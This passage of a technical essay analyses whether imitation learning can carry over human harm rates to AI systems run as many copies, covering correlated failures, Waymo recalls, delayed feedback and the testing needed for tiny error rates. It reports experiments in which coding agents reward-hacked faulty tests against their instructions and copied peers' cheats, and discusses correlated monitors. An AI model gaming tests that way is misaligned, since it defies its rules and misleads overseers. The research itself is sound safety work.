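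Plaut and colleagues show that the total shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times a bound on the excess risk of catastrophe. This factor arises for the same reason as the extra T in Ross and Bagnell's theorem. Since the excess risk shrinks as T grows, the average shortfall per step goes to zero. If each situation is described by one number and there are 100 million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the excess risk is about 1%, the shortfall is at most about 1% of the possible reward, and the learner asks at about 1% of steps. They believe this is the first such guarantee for a learner that faces infinitely many possible situations, can't reset and can make errors it can't undo.

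The growth rates get much worse when it takes more numbers to describe a situation. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers per situation | Steps until excess risk is 10% (2024) | Steps until 10% of steps have a question (2024) | Steps until both are 10% (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
| 10 | 10²¹ | 10⁴² | 10²² |
| 100 | 10²⁰¹ | 10⁴⁰² | 10²⁰² |

The learner has to ask questions across the whole space of situations, and the number of questions needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Language models represent each token with thousands of numbers, though far fewer may matter for safety. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" in high dimensions and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has. Starting with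 a set of recordings could reduce the number of questions considerably.

### Practical versions and the cost of asking

Several robotics projects have built imitators that ask a human for help, but without comparable guarantees. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Menda and colleagues, a relative of DAgger, that gives control back to the human when an ensemble of imitators disagrees too much. A 2021 method by Hoque and colleagues interrupts the human less often. Once it starts asking, it continues until its estimated error falls well below the level that prompted the first question, so the human answers more questions in total. All of these projects ran their experiments in environments that restart.

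The human's workload depends on how often the imitator asks and how long each answer takes. One copy in the running example writes 10 million tokens a year. If it asked about 1.5% of them, the rate in the travel-agency test, the human would get about 400 questions a day. At ten seconds each, answering them would take a little over an hour. That estimate is too low for long documents, because someone choosing the next word on page 40 must first know what the other pages contain. The human would have far fewer questions to answer if the imitator asked about whole actions, such as whether to send an email. When many copies run in parallel, there is also a delay before what one copy learns reaches the others.

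*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the human, on the grounds that a capable mentor can be too costly or impractical at scale. Its learner declines to act on unfamiliar inputs and explores only where it can guarantee that an error won't be catastrophic. If every input is far from anything familiar, the learner cannot begin safely. The regret bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so this approach also has the problem shown in the table.

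*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method that works with existing models and needs no measure of similarity. It extends the copyright protection of Vyas and colleagues to a collection of k models, of which m are safe, though nobody knows which. The sampler picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the m lowest probabilities that the models give that answer, divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R attempts, it declines to answer, and an operator could then pass the request to a person.

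For every prompt and every possible harm, the sampler's rate of that harm is at most R times the average rate of the m safest models. This gives a bound relative to a human only if those models have inherited one.

Longer outputs can make the sampler refuse more often, because the overlap between models can shrink with each token. Kalai and colleagues describe the possibility that even harmless language models may overlap very little in what they would write as a crucial limitation. If two models, one of them safe, have next-token distributions that overlap by 99% at every step, the overlap between their whole texts can be as low as 0.004% over 1,000 tokens. The sampler would then need about 16,000 attempts to answer half of all requests, and its limit on harm would be about 16,000 times the safer model's rate.

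## What changes when many copies run at once

For a harm that happens inside one episode, the expected number of cases is the same whether an operator runs 10,000 episodes one after another on a single copy or one episode on each of 10,000 copies at once. With a limit of p per episode, N copies that run M episodes each cause at most N·M·p harms on average, however strongly their failures depend on one another. The 1,000 minor harms expected each year in the running example could happen one at a time or all on the same afternoon.

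Some harms happen only when many copies go wrong together, and the expected number of individual failures is a poor guide to how likely that is. Copies can also pass errors to one another, and every copy may repeat a mistake until a correction reaches it.

### A thousand actors and one power grid

Suppose 1,000 people each control one power station, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of wrongly shutting it down. On average, one station shuts down per day, which the grid can absorb. The grid collapses if 100 or more stations shut down on the same day.

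If the people err independently, the chance that a particular group of 100 all err on one day is 10⁻³⁰⁰. There are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ possible groups of 100, so the chance of a collapse that day is below 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Suppose copies of an imitator take over the stations. Each copy also errs on one day in 1,000, like the person it replaced, but all the copies err on the same days. The chance of a collapse is then one in 1,000 per day, which means about one collapse every three years.

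The table shows four patterns of error. In all of them, each station's error rate is one in 1,000 and the expected number of shutdowns is one a day.

| Pattern | Chance of at least one shutdown in a day | Chance of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Stations err independently | 63% | below 10⁻¹⁶⁰ |
| On one day in 10,000, a shared cause raises every station's error rate to 20% | 62% | 10⁻⁴ |
| All stations err together | 0.1% | 10⁻³ |
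| On 1% of days, 100 randomly chosen stations err | 1% | 1% |

In the second pattern, the shared cause makes a collapse more than 10¹⁵⁶ times as likely, even though it accounts for only 2% of all errors and the correlation between any two stations is about 0.004. The shared cause acts once in 27 years on average, so an inspector could watch the grid for a decade and see only independent errors.

Strong correlation between copies' failures makes a day without any failure more likely, which suits an operator who mainly wants a clean record. But it also removes the warning that isolated failures give. If errors are independent, the operator sees a shutdown on most days and can look for the cause, whereas copies that always fail together may run for years without a problem before all failing at once.

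### Why per-copy bounds miss joint harms

The copies that all err together would pass any test of a single copy. Each copy's behavior has the same distribution as its human's, so the total variation distance, both KL divergences and the max-divergence are zero. The copies and the independent humans differ only in their joint distributions, which give the probability of every combination of what the 1,000 actors do. The total variation distance between these joint distributions is 0.63, and KL(Q‖P) is 7.9 nats.

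From the individual error rates alone, we can conclude only that a collapse happens on at most 1% of days, because the expected number of shutdowns is one a day and each collapse takes at least 100. The last pattern in the table reaches this limit, so the individual rates can't give a tighter bound. To show that the copies inherit the human operators' low rate of collapse, we need a bound on how far the copies' joint distribution is from that of the people they replace.

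If the operator can show that the copies fail independently, each copy's accuracy matters much less. Doubling every copy's error rate would raise the chance of a collapse only to about 10⁻¹³¹. For joint harms, evidence of independence can therefore be far more valuable than a lower error rate, but the second pattern shows that the independence has to be nearly complete.

### Where the dependence comes from

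If each copy of an exact imitator makes its own random draws, N copies behave jointly like N humans who face the same situations and decide independently. Running many copies therefore does not by itself make their actions depend on one another, so the synchronized power-station copies must share something that the humans didn't.

Copies of a model may share learning errors because they all have the same weights. If one copy has learned a wrong rule for leap days, all of them apply it on the same February 29.

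Copies can also receive the same input. In December 2023, a driverless Waymo taxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backward at an angle. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo described this arrangement of vehicles as exceptionally rare. The two collisions were not independent, because both cars met the same truck with the same software, so multiplying their probabilities would greatly understate the chance of both happening. A shared input, such as an icy road, can also make human errors correlated. Shared input makes the copies worse than a group of humans only if the copies handle it worse than people would.

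A third source is sampling with little randomness. Suppose 1,000 fund managers read the same news, and each independently decides to sell a share with a probability of 55%. The chance that 700 or more sell is below one in 10²⁰. Copies of a model that has learned the 55% exactly and samples at random would behave the same way. If the operator instead sets the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes its most likely action, all 1,000 copies sell. This setting is common because it makes a model predictable, and it usually helps when a harm is rare, but it makes every copy take an action that only a small majority would take under random sampling.

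### Shared errors across language models

Using different models instead of copies of one may not solve the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

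Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If that trend continues, using models from different suppliers will offer less protection as models improve.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, for people as well as models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports a more extreme pattern, in which all 37 models it compared failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. If each model had independently failed half of the questions, the expected number that all 37 failed would be practically zero. So one can't multiply the models' error rates together to estimate how often they all fail. The pattern doesn't prove that the models reason alike, because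 very hard questions or errors in the answer key would also produce it.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms decided independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. With language models, the figure was about 20%. Some applicants rejected by every firm really are weaker, but an applicant whom one model misjudges has far fewer second chances than 20 independent firms would provide.

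The same problem affects safeguards built from several models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites *Nine judges, two effective votes*, a study of panels of models that grade other models' work. By the standard formula, n votes with a correlation of r between any two carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes, so nine votes count as two when r is about 0.44. Dung and Mai (2025) make a similar point about defense in depth, which combines several imperfect protections. If three monitors each miss 1% of harmful acts, together they miss one in a million when their failures are independent, but 1% when all three miss the same acts.

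### One software fault in a whole fleet

Copies of a single model share more than any two different models do, and a 2025 case involving Waymo's cars shows what that can mean in practice. The cars are designed to stop for school buses and also to avoid blocking them. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. After the update, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as being in the way and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

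Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and the recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the defect. The first known event was on September 22. Engineers identified the cause in October, and a fix reached the fleet between November 5 and 17. By then the police had issued 12 citations related to the fault, though no car had hit anyone. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and Waymo considered how often they do before deciding on a recall. But that many human drivers would not all develop the same fault in the same month, as the cars did because they ran the same release.

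Shared software can also help, because one correction reaches every car, whereas nobody could retrain 3,067 drivers in 12 days, but the correction has to work. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the fix had worked, since most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. The fleet has also grown. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the latest recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, because of incidents in which vehicles entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

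The Waymo case shows how a single change can give thousands of copies the same fault at once. The bound for one copy doesn't account for this kind of dependence. The case doesn't test an inherited harm bound, because Waymo's software is not a pure imitator of human drivers.

### One human or a workforce

A bound on the joint distribution needs a human counterpart for the whole set of copies. This counterpart could be either a single person who somehow does all N jobs or a workforce of N different people.

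Comparing the copies to a single person fits the way the bound arises, because if one demonstrator supplied the recordings, the copies inherit that demonstrator's habits. A pharmacist who misremembers a dose will give the wrong dose to every patient who needs that drug. A thousand exact copies will do the same in a thousand pharmacies, and since the imitation is perfect, the error comes entirely from the pharmacist. The comparison therefore isolates the risk that imitation adds, without requiring knowledge of how different people's errors are related. However, no person has ever worked in a thousand pharmacies at once, so one person's record of harmless work is weak evidence about harms that require a thousand workers at once.

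The argument for comparing the copies with a workforce is that they usually replace one, and that many institutions depend on the variety among their workers. A bank asks for two signatures because two people seldom make the same mistake. If each person misses one fraudulent payment in 100 and their errors are independent, one in 10,000 gets through. If two copies miss the same payments, one in 100 gets through. Variety also matters for deliberate harm, since an illegal order to 1,000 clerks will probably reach someone who refuses or reports it, while copies that receive the same order may all comply.

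For harms that need many actors, the workforce seems the better standard, because it measures what society loses when copies replace human workers. But human workers' failures aren't independent either. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport-accident investigator, describes how a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin in January 2026 and sent a human assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop. People learn from the same teachers, read the same news and follow one another, so the figure of 10⁻¹⁶⁰ greatly exaggerates how safe 1,000 human operators would be. Their true rate of joint failure might be closer to the second row of the table, but nobody has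 measured it.

Some evidence suggests that people are more varied than models. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that on creative tasks, different language models' answers resemble one another much more than different people's do. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that the code a model writes varies less than the code it learned from, and that raising the temperature or changing the prompt doesn't restore the variety. Copies of a model like that would not match the variety of a human workforce, even if each output looked human.

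People disagree about how alike deployed systems will be. In the discussion under *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, Evan Hubinger expects that if future AI systems are similar enough, either all of them will turn against their operators at once or none will. A critic replied that developers will fine-tune systems on different data for different jobs, which could make some safe and others unsafe. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning mostly determines which task an already general system does. The critic's objection is much weaker for copies with the same weights and instructions.

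### When one copy's output is another's input

So far the copies have shared weights or inputs without communicating. If they read each other's work, one copy's error can cause another's, which can raise the average number of harms as well as the variance. Suppose each harmful act leads other copies to commit R further ones on average. If R is below 1, the average total, including the original act, is 1/(1 − R). That is 2 acts when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the harm can keep spreading until it runs out of copies. The limit N·M·p still holds, but only if p is high enough to cover episodes in which a copy reads the harmful work of others. A rate measured on isolated copies doesn't include those episodes.

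*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested this kind of spread. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade them to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs. An agent could follow these rules by submitting a program that failed the faulty test or by reporting the problem, or it could cheat by making the program return the answer the test expected.

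Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated in 7% of cases. In teams, agents could open a file with their teammates' earlier programs, each labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of the effect came from the acceptance itself, since 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading only a sentence explaining that the system accepts programs that pass the visible tests.

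Rejecting a cheat helped less than one might expect, because a cheat left in the record still shows other agents a method that works. In one experiment, a second agent reviewed each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw the cheats in the record, nearly all labeled as rejected, and 34% of those agents still cheated.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbors, without labels. Each network included one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On one of the two problems, the share of cheaters among the remaining agents grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% after three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On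 the other problem, no agent copied the planted cheat, so R evidently depends a great deal on the task.

The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. For another OpenAI model, gpt-4.1, seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a DeepMind experiment in which nobody planted a cheat. One of 100 agents working on 71 open problems found a flaw in the scoring system, and the exploit spread through a shared library of successful submissions and later through direct messages. Some agents objected, but a group of other agents adopted it under competitive pressure.

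These agents are not pure imitators, because their developers trained them further to complete tasks and please users, but imitation may still explain some of their behavior. Vaid notes that people, too, break rules more readily after seeing others break them without consequences, and that models learn from text by such people. If so, even an exact imitator would copy some of its colleagues' cheating. The demonstrator's rate of harm would then have to be estimated from people who work in groups and see each other's violations, since someone working alone might cheat far less.

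As with harms that span several episodes, we can treat everything the copies write as a single trajectory and compare it with what a group of people would write if they read each other's work in the same way. The total variation distances then add up over all the copies' tokens. If the distance is one in a million per token, the distances sum to 1 once 1,000 copies have each written 1,000 tokens, which makes the bound vacuous. The per-token distance must also be an average over text from such groups, and ordinary training data may contain very little of that text.

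Copies can affect each other without exchanging messages. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, distinguishes failures that spread between agents from those that start in a shared environment, such as a code repository that all of a company's agents use. Content in the repository that leads one agent astray can do the same to every agent that reads it. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring the agents with a different model, ideally one from another family.

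### Acting before the correction arrives

Many copies also learn more slowly than one copy taking the same total number of actions. A single imitator that can ask the human for help may learn from each answer before it acts again. When 1,000 copies act at the same time, none of them knows what the others are about to learn, so all 1,000 may make the same mistake in the same unfamiliar situation before the first correction arrives.

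Running many copies between updates raises the limit on total mistakes. In one standard learning method, the learner keeps a list of possible rules, one of which is correct, and follows the majority of those that remain. Every mistake eliminates at least half of the list, so a learner that starts with 1,024 rules makes at most ten mistakes. If 1,000 copies act between updates, they can make 1,000 mistakes in one round and still eliminate only half of the list, so the limit for the whole group is 10,000.

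Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, give a general version. They measure regret, the learner's total loss beyond that of the best fixed policy. Suppose a method's regret over n actions is at most f(n) when feedback is immediate, and that feedback now arrives d actions late. One can run d + 1 separate learners in rotation, so that each receives its feedback before its next turn. Each learner takes only n/(d + 1) actions, and adding up their regrets gives

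total regret ≤ (d + 1) · f(n / (d + 1))

For N copies that act together and then share what they learned, d + 1 equals N. Many methods have regret that grows like √n, so the limit becomes √(N·n). If we ignore constants, the limit is about 1,000 for one copy taking a million actions and about 32,000 for a thousand copies taking 1,000 actions each, although the total number of actions is the same.

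This multiplication applies when the situations can follow any pattern, even one an adversary chooses. If they are independent draws from a fixed source, Joulani and colleagues show that delay only adds a term to the regret, roughly the largest number of actions awaiting feedback at once. The thousand copies would then have a regret of around 2,000. Ordinary customers' questions may be close to independent draws, but the multiplication applies again if an attacker finds a prompt that works and sends it to every copy before the next update.

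Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, confirm that serving many users at once creates this kind of delay. They report that, for a fixed delay d, no method can keep regret over T actions from growing in proportion to √(T(d + 1)) in the general case, or to (d + 1)·ln T in an easier class of problems where regret without delay grows only with the logarithm of T. They also give methods that match the best known rates for varying delays without knowing the delays in advance. In these results, a single piece of feedback that arrives very late adds little regret, but many actions waiting for feedback at the same time, as is normal in a large deployment, add much more.

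Delayed updates are less dangerous for the pessimistic imitator of Cohen and colleagues, because it queries the human when plausible models disagree. Outdated weights don't break the limit on each action as long as the true model is still in the imitator's top set. The delay does make more work for the human, who may get the same question from 1,000 copies before any of them can use the answer.

Most deployed language models don't learn from their episodes, so their delay lasts until the developer releases a corrected version. In the school-bus case, 44 days passed between the first known event and the start of the repair. At the rate of the running example, the deployment would complete about 120 million episodes in that time, and a fault that causes harm once in a million episodes would cause harm about 120 times.

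An operator can reduce the number of copies that share a new fault by releasing each version to a few of them first. If 1,000 of the 100,000 copies run a new version for a week, they complete about 190,000 episodes, and any fault in it can affect only 1% of the deployment. A harm that occurs in one in a million episodes has about a 17% chance of appearing that week. In the other 83% of cases, the fault that causes it reaches the remaining 99,000 copies unnoticed.

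## What per-token error rates would keep a guarantee meaningful

The bounds so far give a limit on harm for a given error per token. An operator who promises a limit has to start from that limit and calculate the largest error per token it allows. In the running example, 100,000 copies write 10¹² tokens a year in 10⁹ episodes of 1,000 tokens each. The human causes the minor harm in one episode in a million and the grave harm in one in a trillion.

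### Solving for the allowed error

Suppose the operator gives a relative guarantee that the imitator will cause each harm at most twice as often as the human. Under the additive bound, Q(B) ≤ P(B) + T·e, the promise holds if T·e is no larger than P(B), so

e ≤ P(B) / T

The total variation distance per token can then be at most 10⁻⁹ for the minor harm and 10⁻¹⁵ for the grave one. These limits don't depend on the number of episodes or copies, because those numbers multiply the human's expected harms and the imitator's by the same factor.

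With max-divergence, the factor e^(T·d) must not exceed 2, so

d ≤ ln 2 / T ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁴ nats

This allowance is the same for every harm, however rare. It is much larger than 10⁻¹⁵ but still strict, because it applies to every token after every possible text. The imitator may never make a token more than 1.0007 times as probable as the human would. Many operators prevent a model from choosing its least likely tokens, to avoid odd output. Removing tokens that hold 5% of the probability makes every remaining token about 1.05 times as probable, an increase more than 70 times as large as the allowance.

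Suppose the operator gives an absolute guarantee of at most 0.01 harms a year beyond those that a perfect imitator would cause. The additive bound allows 10¹²·e extra harms, so e can be at most 10⁻¹⁴, and every added copy lowers that limit. With a million copies the limit would be 10⁻¹⁵, the same as the relative guarantee requires for the grave harm, and with more copies the absolute guarantee would be stricter.

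Under an absolute guarantee, the allowed max-divergence d depends on how often the human causes the harm. A perfect imitator would cause 0.001 grave harms a year. Multiplying that by 11 adds 0.01 harms a year, so d can be as large as 0.0024 nats. The imitator would also cause 1,000 minor harms a year. To add no more than 0.01 to that total, the factor can be at most 1.00001 and d at most 10⁻⁸ nats.

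Some harms build up across the whole deployment, such as leaking a database one record at a time. The harm event then covers all 10¹² tokens, and keeping its probability to at most twice that of a human workforce requires a max-divergence of at most ln 2/10¹² per token. The last row of the table uses an assumed probability of one in a million per year that the workforce would cause such a harm.

| Promise | Allowed total variation distance per token | Allowed max-divergence per token, in nats |
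|---|---|---|
| Minor harm at most twice as often as the human | 10⁻⁹ | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Grave harm at most twice as often as the human | 10⁻¹⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| At most 0.01 extra minor harms a year | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| At most 0.01 extra grave harms a year | 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Deployment-wide harm at most twice as likely as with a human workforce | 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The divergence that training reduces, KL(P‖Q), would have to be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token to guarantee that the minor harm no more than doubles. The same guarantee for the grave harm would require at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Estimates for large models are around 0.05 nats per token or more. If Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for Chinchilla held at every scale, even an infinitely large model would need about 10⁴³ training tokens to meet the limit for the minor harm.

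### The allowance at a large provider's volume

Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, reports that Google's products processed over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion in May 2024. Rijo reported 32 billion tokens a minute for Google's model APIs in October, 40% more than three months before. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports 250 trillion tokens in one week of November on a single service that offers many companies' models. Hale (2026), in *'Today, the token economy is emerging'*, reports more than 140 trillion tokens a day for China as a whole.

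The table converts these figures to yearly rates and applies the same promise of 0.01 extra harms a year.

| Deployment | Tokens per year | Allowed total variation distance per token |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 10¹² | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Google, May 2024 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Google, May 2025 | 5.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Google, May 2026 | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Google's model APIs, October 2026 | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
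| OpenRouter, November 2026 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| China, July 2026 | 5.1 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

These volumes are too high for the formula because they include everything a model reads. Models read more as the use of agents spreads, since agents reread their own work dozens or even hundreds of times during a task. According to OpenRouter, agents' share of its tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. If models wrote only 1% of the tokens Google processes, the allowance for May 2026 would be 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, still nearly 400 times stricter than in the running example. Google's total also covers many products and several models, so no single imitator would have to meet that allowance alone.

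The trend matters more than any one figure. Google's volume grew 330-fold in two years. A company that made this promise in 2024 and grew as fast would have had to cut its error rate per token by a factor of 330 to keep it.

### How many trials a test needs

The simplest evidence for a low error rate is a long run without failures. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3. So n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. Establishing a rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per token would take 3 × 10¹⁵ tokens without a failure, or 3,000 years of output from the running example.

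Google processes that many tokens in about a month, but volume is only part of the problem. In this calculation, a failure is a departure from what the human would have written, which nobody can recognize from a single token. If a person writes "large" 60% of the time and "big" 40% of the time, either word is consistent with perfect imitation.

Testers can instead look for the harms directly. To show that the imitator causes the minor harm in at most two episodes out of a million, they need 1.5 million episodes without it. A reviewer who reads one episode a minute can read about 120,000 a year, so 13 reviewers could finish in a year. Testing for the grave harm would take 1.5 trillion episodes and 13 million reviewers. An automated grader could do most of the reading. If it missed a random 1% of harms, the test would need only 1% more episodes, but if it always missed one kind of harm, no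 number of episodes would reveal that kind.

A test that tolerates no failures can also reject a good imitator. Over 1.5 trillion episodes, an imitator exactly as safe as the human would cause an average of 1.5 grave harms, so it would fail the test 78% of the time. To pass such an imitator nine times out of ten and still rule out twice the human's rate, a test needs about 13 trillion episodes and has to tolerate up to 17 harms. Nobody could run it on real patients or real power stations, because even a perfect imitator would cause about 13 grave harms. A simulated test would avoid those harms, but its result would be only as reliable as the simulation.

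Actual tests are much smaller. Jones and colleagues note that safety evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A thousand harmless answers show only that the rate is below 0.3%, a limit more than a billion times the allowed rate for the grave harm. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues extend such evidence by about three orders of magnitude, but reaching the allowed rate would require nine.

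No finite sample can establish a cap on max-divergence, because an imitator could be much more likely than the human to produce an output too rare to appear in the sample. Access to the model's weights does not solve this, because nobody can calculate the human's probability of producing that output.

### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Aviation engineers reached the same limit decades ago. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight computer whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. If it handles ten inputs a second, it processes 360,000 inputs per mission, so the failure rate per input must be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. That is close to the 10⁻¹⁵ per token needed for the grave harm, although a failure on an input can be observed, unlike a departure from human behavior.

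A computer that just met the requirement would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing ten computers side by side would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten. Copies of a language model are much cheaper, so AI developers can run larger tests. But the lower cost also lets them deploy far more copies, so each copy needs a lower error rate to meet any absolute guarantee.

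Finding and fixing enough faults to reach the required rate can take far too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement in a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed its bugs. On the fitted trend, the program would reach the required rate after the removal of 23 bugs, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. They found similar results for the other five programs, even though they assumed that the trend would continue down to the required rate.

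Combining several programs does not avoid the problem either. If three programs each fail once in a million inputs and their failures are independent, a majority vote fails about three times in a trillion. But ordinary testing cannot confirm that the failures are independent. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who assumed independence from that result would claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found many more joint failures than independent failures would produce.

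Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approach the question through belief. They imagine an observer who starts with no opinion about how reliable a system is and then watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. The observer's probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore 50%. The same formula applies to episodes. After a million harmless test episodes, the running example would have a 0.1% chance of completing its first year of 10⁹ episodes without the harm. A harmless first year would raise the chance for the second year to 50% if the volume stayed the same. If the volume grew sevenfold, as Google's did between 2025 and 2026, the chance would be only 12.5%, because the harmless record would cover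 far fewer episodes than the year ahead.

An observer who starts with a strong opinion can reach higher confidence, but nearly all of that confidence comes from the opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in those odds before the test begins.

One possible basis for that belief is the developer's record. If ten earlier products all met the requirement, and an eleventh is as likely to succeed as each of them was, an observer with no other information should give it a 92% chance. That leaves an 8% chance that the product fails a requirement stated in billionths. The estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a new generation of AI models.

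Mathematical proof is another candidate. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to make errors in proofs much rarer, but pointed out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. Theorems about imitation have the same limitation, because users in deployment may be unlike any in the recordings.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its most demanding level, although another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a lower reliability requirement or give up on establishing the original one by experiment, and found neither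 option appealing.

### Counting only harmful departures

Most departures from the human do no harm. If f is the probability that a departure leads to the harm, the additive bound becomes

Q(B) ≤ P(B) + T·e·f

If e is 10⁻⁶, a relative guarantee for the grave harm holds as long as f is at most 10⁻⁹. Without f, e itself would have to be 10⁻¹⁵, which is a much stricter requirement. But establishing f requires deciding which outcomes count as harm and following departures to see where they lead, so the bound no longer covers harms that nobody has thought of.

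The relaxation also disappears when the imitator's error is large. If the imitator departs from the human at one token in 20, practically every 1,000-token episode contains a departure, and f becomes the imitator's overall rate of harm. Measuring f is then the same as measuring Q(B), so the comparison with the human adds nothing.

A compromise is to compare the human and the imitator on a coarse record of each episode instead of its full text. For an agent that manages a company's accounts, the record might contain only payments, recipients and deleted files. Discarding the rest can't increase the divergence, and it removes harmless differences in wording, such as "but" for "however". A bound on the remaining divergence covers every harm visible in the record, including harms nobody listed.

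This has two drawbacks. The record omits harm done through wording, such as a message that talks someone out of seeing a doctor, so whoever designs it must judge in advance where harm can occur. The requirement also stays just as strict even though the measured divergence is smaller. For the grave harm, the total variation distance between the two sets of records must still be at most one in a trillion per episode.

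Counting consequential actions makes testing much easier when there are few of them. Butler and Finelli calculated that if their flight computer received only one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time to the first failure would fall from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They doubted that this would help real-time systems, which handle many inputs. They also warned that slower systems usually take longer to test and that someone must judge each answer.

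The idea suits some AI agents better. Suppose an agent takes one irreversible action a day, and simulating the decision takes ten minutes. Under the same requirement, continuous simulation would take about 7,900 years on one copy to produce the first expected failure, but about a month on 100,000 copies. For 95% confidence, testers would need to run those 100,000 copies for about three months without a failure and judge 1.2 billion decisions. Judging that many is conceivable if a program can check the results, for example by verifying that every backup still exists. The test also requires that the agent can't do irreversible damage through any of its other actions.

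### Human checks and fewer copies

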